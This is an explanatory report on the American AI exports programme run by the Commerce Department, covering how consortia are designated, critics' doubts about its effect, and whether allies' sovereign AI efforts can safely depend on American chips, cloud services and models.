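A French company that keeps its weights private would need the National Champions Initiative. Under it, Commerce can in exceptional cases let a foreign company supply the models or be the largest hardware supplier, but only in a package for its home country. The French company could supply the model for a package sold in France but not for one sold in Poland. This lets the programme support a partner's AI industry without helping it compete with American companies elsewhere.

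Commerce judges whether each proposal serves the national interest, considering compliance with the programme's rules, the executive order's aims, national security and cybersecurity. It does not score or rank the proposals. A proposal is usually stronger if its target market has proven demand and American support could persuade a buyer to choose American technology over technology from a country of concern. But Commerce can select packages for any foreign market, and there is no limit on how many.

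Commerce received 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It had planned to check each application in about two weeks and decide within another 60 days. Even complete applications filed on the last day should therefore have had an answer by late September, but the first selections came on 16 November. By then the programme had become the American SI Exports Program, because federal agencies have had to call AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) since 29 September. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026), the web page of the office that receives applications, uses the new term.

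The 33 chosen consortia represent 42 per cent of the applications. They have 19 anchor companies between them, so several companies lead more than one consortium, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

### What designation is worth

Commerce "designates" the packages it selects and puts them on a menu that American officials present to foreign governments and companies. A designated package's members may also receive introductions and advocacy, a place at official events, faster review of export licence applications, and priority referral to the federal financing agencies. Commerce promises at least one of these, when officials judge it to be in the national interest. It does not promise that BIS will grant a licence, that an agency will lend money or that a buyer will sign a contract. It can also support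 companies outside the programme.

Faster licence review helps little in Poland, where most chip exports no longer need a licence. It could help more with a package for the Gulf, or one that sends chips to a local company in Malaysia.

Designation does not protect a package against new export controls. In June 2026, while companies were still preparing their applications, the administration told the AI developer Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. A foreign ministry that had bought applications running on one of those models would have had to replace the model. Brookings argued that the instruction "set fire" to the administration's export strategy. Axios reported in mid-June that officials and Anthropic staff had not yet found a solution (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

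### Full packages and single deals

Salesforce, an American business-software company, leads one of the designated consortia. Its package runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud system on American infrastructure, and uses Informatica software to manage data (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*). Its AI agents use Salesforce's own xGen models and other companies' models through the Agentforce platform.

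Salesforce did not have to name a buyer, but it had to offer all five layers, even though customers can buy only the ones they want. A health ministry with its own data centre could take only the agents that answer patients' questions, and American officials could still promote the sale as part of the programme. The full-stack requirement therefore affects which sellers can qualify for the programme more than what foreign customers buy.

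A second route, for consortia formed around a particular foreign deal, opened for applications on 30 November 2026. These consortia need to supply only the layers that the deal requires, so a company that makes diagnostic software could apply to serve the same health ministry without finding partners to supply chips. This route suits smaller specialists better. It should also make the government's contribution easier to judge, because officials will know who the buyer is and can ask which competitors the buyer is considering and what financing it lacks.

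### Would the companies sell it anyway?

In June 2026, Winter-Levy and Tawil warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. They wanted the administration to treat it as economic statecraft, using federal help to bring about deals that serve American strategy. The newsletter Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* had similarly argued that the April notice did little to stop companies drifting towards easy markets. It also warned that officials might favour deals backed by well-connected companies. Commerce's decision not to use a scoring formula makes that risk harder to rule out, since outsiders cannot check its choices against published weights.

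The November selections give the critics some support. Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake all lead consortia, and companies of that size rarely need an embassy to introduce them. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Commerce's rules favoured such companies by requiring anchors to have experience abroad. Armada (2026), a less familiar San Francisco company that sells AI infrastructure, also announced that it would lead a team. Official backing could make more difference to Armada, since foreign ministries may never have heard of it.

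A large company can still need help with a particular sale. Microsoft, for example, might sell easily in Germany but lose a contract in a poorer country to a Chinese bidder with cheaper financing. The list of anchors is therefore not enough to show whether the programme changes anything. Better evidence would be a sale in which federal advocacy, a loan or a faster licence changed the buyer's choice.

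How much is wasted on a sale that did not need help also depends on the kind of support. An official who recommends Salesforce to a government that already planned to buy from it loses only the time spent on the meeting. A federal loan for the same sale could use up money that might have won a contested one. CNAS's advice therefore matters most for financing, but Commerce's notice does not require applicants to show that private lenders have refused them.

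The administration argues that widespread use of American AI strengthens the economy and national security, and reduces other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) that the programme would also deepen ties with allies. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the India summit that developing countries were falling behind in adopting AI. A ready-made package could help a government that lacks the staff to choose chips, models and security software separately, and the Tech Prosperity Corps could help it use them.

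Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* gives another reason for official involvement, arguing that importing countries often pursue poor plans, such as training a leading model on 100,000 H100s or running all their AI at home despite record electricity prices. He wants the United States to actively seek deals in which American companies build and run a data centre for American-made AI systems. His argument supports export promotion in general more than it supports this programme, which leaves companies to propose the packages and the markets. In August 2026, GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* noted that Commerce seemed to be relying on industry for strategic direction, and questioned whether companies with working sales channels needed the programme.

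No signed export deal appears to have come from the programme by early December 2026. That is weak evidence against the programme, since Commerce had named the first consortia less than three weeks earlier and large infrastructure contracts take months to negotiate. A week after the selections, Commerce announced a chip deal with Qatar worth tens of billions of dollars. But the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) mentions neither the export programme nor any designated consortium, and presents the deal as a successor to President Trump's May 2025 economic agreement with Qatar. GPPi had warned that Washington might credit the programme with deals that would have happened anyway, but Commerce did not do so with the Qatar deal.

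## Should allies' sovereign AI run on American technology?

The American AI Exports Program offers foreign governments sovereignty as well as technology. American officials use "sovereignty" to mean a country's control over how it uses AI and where its data stays, which it can keep while buying American systems. Many of the governments they are selling to also want protection against changes in American policy.

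### The American case

The administration defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), delivered in New Delhi in February 2026. American companies would supply many of the components, but the country would own the infrastructure and keep it, along with its data, models and policies, within its borders and under its control. Kratsios thought complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country because the AI stack is so complex, and that a government attempting it would fall behind. He advised governments to buy the best systems now while their own companies develop alternatives.

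The United States would benefit too. Foreign sales help pay for the next generation of chips and models. Programmers who learn American tools write software that works best with them, so American designs tend to become international standards. Washington can also attach conditions to exports, as it did when the Emirates agreed to align their security regulations with America's in return for chips. Much of the market is already foreign. Kratsios told the summit that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States.

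Kratsios also promised that Washington was not pursuing "vendor-lock-in". That is hard to reconcile with the strategic argument, because a supplier has the most influence over customers who would find it hard to leave. IFP had recommended selling cloud services to less close allies partly because those customers would find it harder to switch.

### Do refused buyers turn to China?

Supporters of exports argue that a country that cannot get American AI will buy Chinese AI instead. The evidence differs for chips and models.

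Huawei's growing market share in China does not show that foreign buyers prefer its chips, because American controls have limited what Nvidia can offer there. Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's reached 28 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported that Chinese suppliers together had passed half the market. Strong demand at home may also leave Huawei with fewer chips to export.

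Huawei's foreign AI chip business looks much less developed. In June 2026 it was still only considering deploying its Ascend chips in Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). It was also competing to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government, and the Trump administration was preparing a rival offer, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting.

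Malaysia's government is the furthest along of those known to be considering Chinese AI chips. In September 2026 it was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a sovereign AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). No foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before, according to Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*. Malaysia had signed nothing, and the number of chips was unclear. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 line was still in limited production.

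Malaysia does not fit well with the argument that refusals drive buyers to China, because Washington had not refused it. In September 2026 a Malaysian-owned company could still buy American chips without a licence. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reports that the AI project was meant to give the country more control over its data. Fear of future restrictions may have played a part, since Washington had drafted worldwide licensing rules that spring. But if Malaysia does sign with Huawei, the November rule cannot be the whole explanation.

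Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese chips. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so factory capacity doesn't limit supply. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, found that Chinese models accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 per cent for American models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one automated system can fetch the same model many times while a popular service may need only one copy. Even so, Chinese developers were clearly competitive in open models while Huawei was still looking for its first large foreign customers for its AI chips.

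Selling more American chips would not necessarily reverse this, because Chinese open models run on them. Commerce excludes Chinese models from the packages it promotes, but a government that buys only the hardware could presumably download one itself. American developers would compete more directly by publishing good open models.

### The case against dependence

In *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), Pablo Chavez, a former policy executive at Google and Microsoft, argues that the American offer does not address the reason many countries want sovereign AI. They want protection in case Washington restricts access or uses their dependence as leverage. He counted nearly 130 government-backed sovereign AI projects in more than 50 countries by January 2026, over three times as many as in 2024. Not all of them are reactions to Washington, since governments also want to support local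 languages, build up domestic companies and avoid relying on a single supplier.

Chavez describes the administration's version of sovereignty as control at the point of deployment. A health ministry can decide which patients' records an American system may read and which rules the system must follow. But the ministry has no guarantee that it can keep buying the most advanced chips and models, or move its work elsewhere if American policy changes. Companies that answered Commerce's request for comment raised the same problem, probably because their foreign customers had raised it with them.

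The CLOUD Act can also require a provider subject to US jurisdiction to hand over records it controls, even if they are stored abroad. A customer can limit what the provider is able to disclose by encrypting its data and keeping the keys, but the legal power remains. The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which sets criteria for buying cloud services, treats dependence on technology from outside the EU as a weakness. Chavez accepts that some European requirements address real security risks, but thinks others are trade barriers presented as sovereignty measures.

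European officials worry about a "kill switch", meaning that Washington could order an American supplier to stop serving them. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court itself. Even if so, European institutions had reason to worry that others might lose access.

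American chip policy gives these worries some support. Kratsios told the Delhi audience that President Trump had repealed the Diffusion Rule, but its text remained in force for another nine months. About two weeks after the speech, the press reported the draft that would have extended licensing to almost every country. As the trade publication Capacity noted in *Washington* (2026), governments would have needed American permission to build the sovereign AI programmes they had set up to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. Commerce withdrew that draft, but in November BIS imposed a licence requirement on five countries within days of releasing its text.

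Suppliers can restrict sales more than the law requires. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The new rule required licences but did not ban sales. The halt may have been temporary while the companies worked out how to comply. But a supplier's caution could delay a buyer by months, even if BIS would eventually have approved the sale.

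Malaysia also had trouble finding out who would be affected. A minister admitted that officials lacked proper records of the country's chip customers, and the government asked Washington for the importers' names, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). A government that does not know who owns the advanced chips on its territory has a sovereignty problem, whichever country the chips come from.

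None of these episodes shows Washington shutting down an ally's existing AI systems to extract a concession. BIS let data centres keep using chips they had received during the confusion over the Diffusion Rule, and aimed the November rule at Chinese customers and diversion. The changes are good evidence that American terms are unpredictable, but weaker evidence that Washington would exploit an ally's dependence.

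### A hospital system in three versions

The risk depends heavily on which part of the system is American. Suppose a country's public hospitals use AI to summarise patients' records, and relations with Washington then break down.

If an ally runs its own data centre with American chips, Washington could block new chips and spare parts and forbid American companies to service the machines. New shipments could stop within days, although the November rule let some shipments already on their way continue for 30 days under certain conditions, according to Morrison Foerster. The installed chips would keep running, but the hospitals would be relying on Nvidia's August 2025 statement that its chips contain no kill switch.

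They would then lose capacity slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 6 per cent a year. A data centre could therefore run for several years without replacements, though it would fall further behind newer ones. The hospitals would also need a model they could run there. If they used a closed American model over the internet, Washington could cut them off almost at once with an order like the one it gave Anthropic in June 2026.

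**An American company's cloud region.** A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider operates in one area. It may be near the hospitals that use it, but the provider controls the accounts and the software. If Washington imposed sanctions that barred the company from serving the customer, the service could end within hours or days. A similarly quick cutoff happened in July 2025, when Microsoft stopped serving Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, because of European Union sanctions. Microsoft restored the service about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court.

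The hospitals would keep only what they could use elsewhere, such as copies of their records and software that works on another provider's machines. Contracts can reduce the risk. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to store copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. But a copy of the code is little help without spare computers and staff who know how to run it.

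The November licence requirement covers Malaysia and four other countries but exempts American companies. In those countries, the hospitals would therefore get more reliable upgrades from the cloud region than from a national data centre, though they would have less control.

If the hospitals run an openly released model in their own country, Washington cannot recall the weights they have copied. It could discourage American developers from publishing later versions, or forbid them to, but the hospitals would notice only gradually, as their model became outdated. Beijing could do the same with a Chinese model.

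The hospitals would still need chips, but far fewer than a developer needs for training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so one copy fits on two standard servers with eight chips each. Serving a whole country's hospitals would take many copies, but a government could plausibly keep enough spare servers to maintain an essential service for years. A country that wants to protect its hospitals from a sudden cut-off may get more for its money from a tested open model and some spare hardware than from trying to train a leading model of its own.

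### Replies and the middle position

The administration can reply that Chinese suppliers could also stop selling to countries that chose them instead of American ones, and that using Huawei's chips may expose a buyer to American penalties. BIS described the November rule as compatible with "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". American companies also have a strong reason to keep serving allies, since one politically motivated cut-off would frighten customers in other countries.

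In Consensus Drift's *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, Chavez accepts part of the American case. He agrees with Kratsios that most countries cannot wait until they are self-sufficient. He takes "it's yours" seriously as a promise about where the equipment sits and who operates it, but points out that Washington keeps leverage over upgrades, replacements and the most advanced models. He also doubts that American companies want to hand over infrastructure, because most of them make their money from services they run themselves.

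Chavez wants Washington to offer clear terms for suspending service and practical rights to move data and software elsewhere. This would reduce the United States' freedom of action to some extent, but it would make the export programme easier to sell. Later administrations could change any promise that rests on regulation alone. A contract that compensates the customer if service stops would be more convincing, at least for a country that mainly fears losing money, but compensation would not do much for a hospital that has lost its software.

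Researchers at Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies recommend "managed interdependence". As Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) explains, a government would first map which foreign suppliers each part of its AI depends on, then diversify where it can and build only what is realistic. Common technical standards would make switching suppliers easier. This is more sensible than trying to own everything, and the hospital example suggests starting with data, the ability to run open models, and enough local computing power for essential services.

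Having several suppliers helps less with chips than with models and cloud operators, where European, Indian and openly published alternatives exist. A country could buy chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google and still depend on American export law for all three. Buying from Huawei would reduce that dependence but carry some legal risk. Companies in Singapore and Malaysia have tried to work with both American and Chinese technology, but Okun and Viterale (2026) argue in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that this is becoming harder.

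A country can also gain leverage by making something the United States needs. Chavez sees this possibility in Pax Silica, whose members contribute to the supply chain instead of only buying finished systems. The Netherlands would be much harder to cut off than a country that only imports servers because it makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, but few countries have anything comparable to offer.

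### What allies are building

The European Union is trying to own more of its computing power. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Poland and the three Baltic states later proposed one that would cost about €3 billion. Such centres would give European researchers and companies computing power under European law. But they would probably run mostly on American chips, so they would protect users more from the CLOUD Act than from export controls.

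India combines public control with heavy American investment. In 2024 its government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing time, organises public data and funds models in Indian languages. Google has since announced a $15 billion AI centre in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft plans to spend $17.5 billion in India. Together, these commitments are about 26 times the Mission's budget. At the Delhi summit, American officials presented India as central to their vision of AI sovereignty, according to The Tribune's *US says India central to 'AI sovereignty' vision*. Indian officials, however, described their own programme as a way to reduce dependence on foreign infrastructure.

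The Mission can still matter despite the difference in money, because it decides which Indian researchers and companies get subsidised computing power and supports models for languages that American developers may neglect. For this reason, Brookings considers India's approach a good example of managed interdependence. But American chips remain central to public and private AI in India, so the country has more control over how it uses computing power than over where its next chips come from.

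The United Arab Emirates can afford to buy American systems while building its own industry. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its spending there would total $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029. The Emirati company G42 is expanding alongside the American providers, and a government research institute in Abu Dhabi has published open models called Falcon since 2023. Chavez regards the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as the clearest tests of Kratsios's advice to buy now while developing national companies, and doubts that poorer countries could pay for both.

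Some people in the United States also fear that Washington is giving away too much in these large Gulf projects. While chips are in short supply, those installed in Abu Dhabi are unavailable to data centres in Texas. A host country that controls the land and electricity for a very large cluster also gains influence over the American companies that rely on it. Washington has less leverage after delivery, because the chips would keep running even if it stopped further sales. The Biden administration tried to limit this risk by requiring the big cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

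The preliminary Emirati agreement deals with the problem differently, by giving American companies four-fifths of the chips. They can then decide how most of the computing power is used, although the host still has influence over the site. Approving exports in small batches also helps, because it gives the buyer a reason to keep its promises until the next licence. But a buyer that has to earn each batch has less of the certainty that sovereign AI was supposed to provide.
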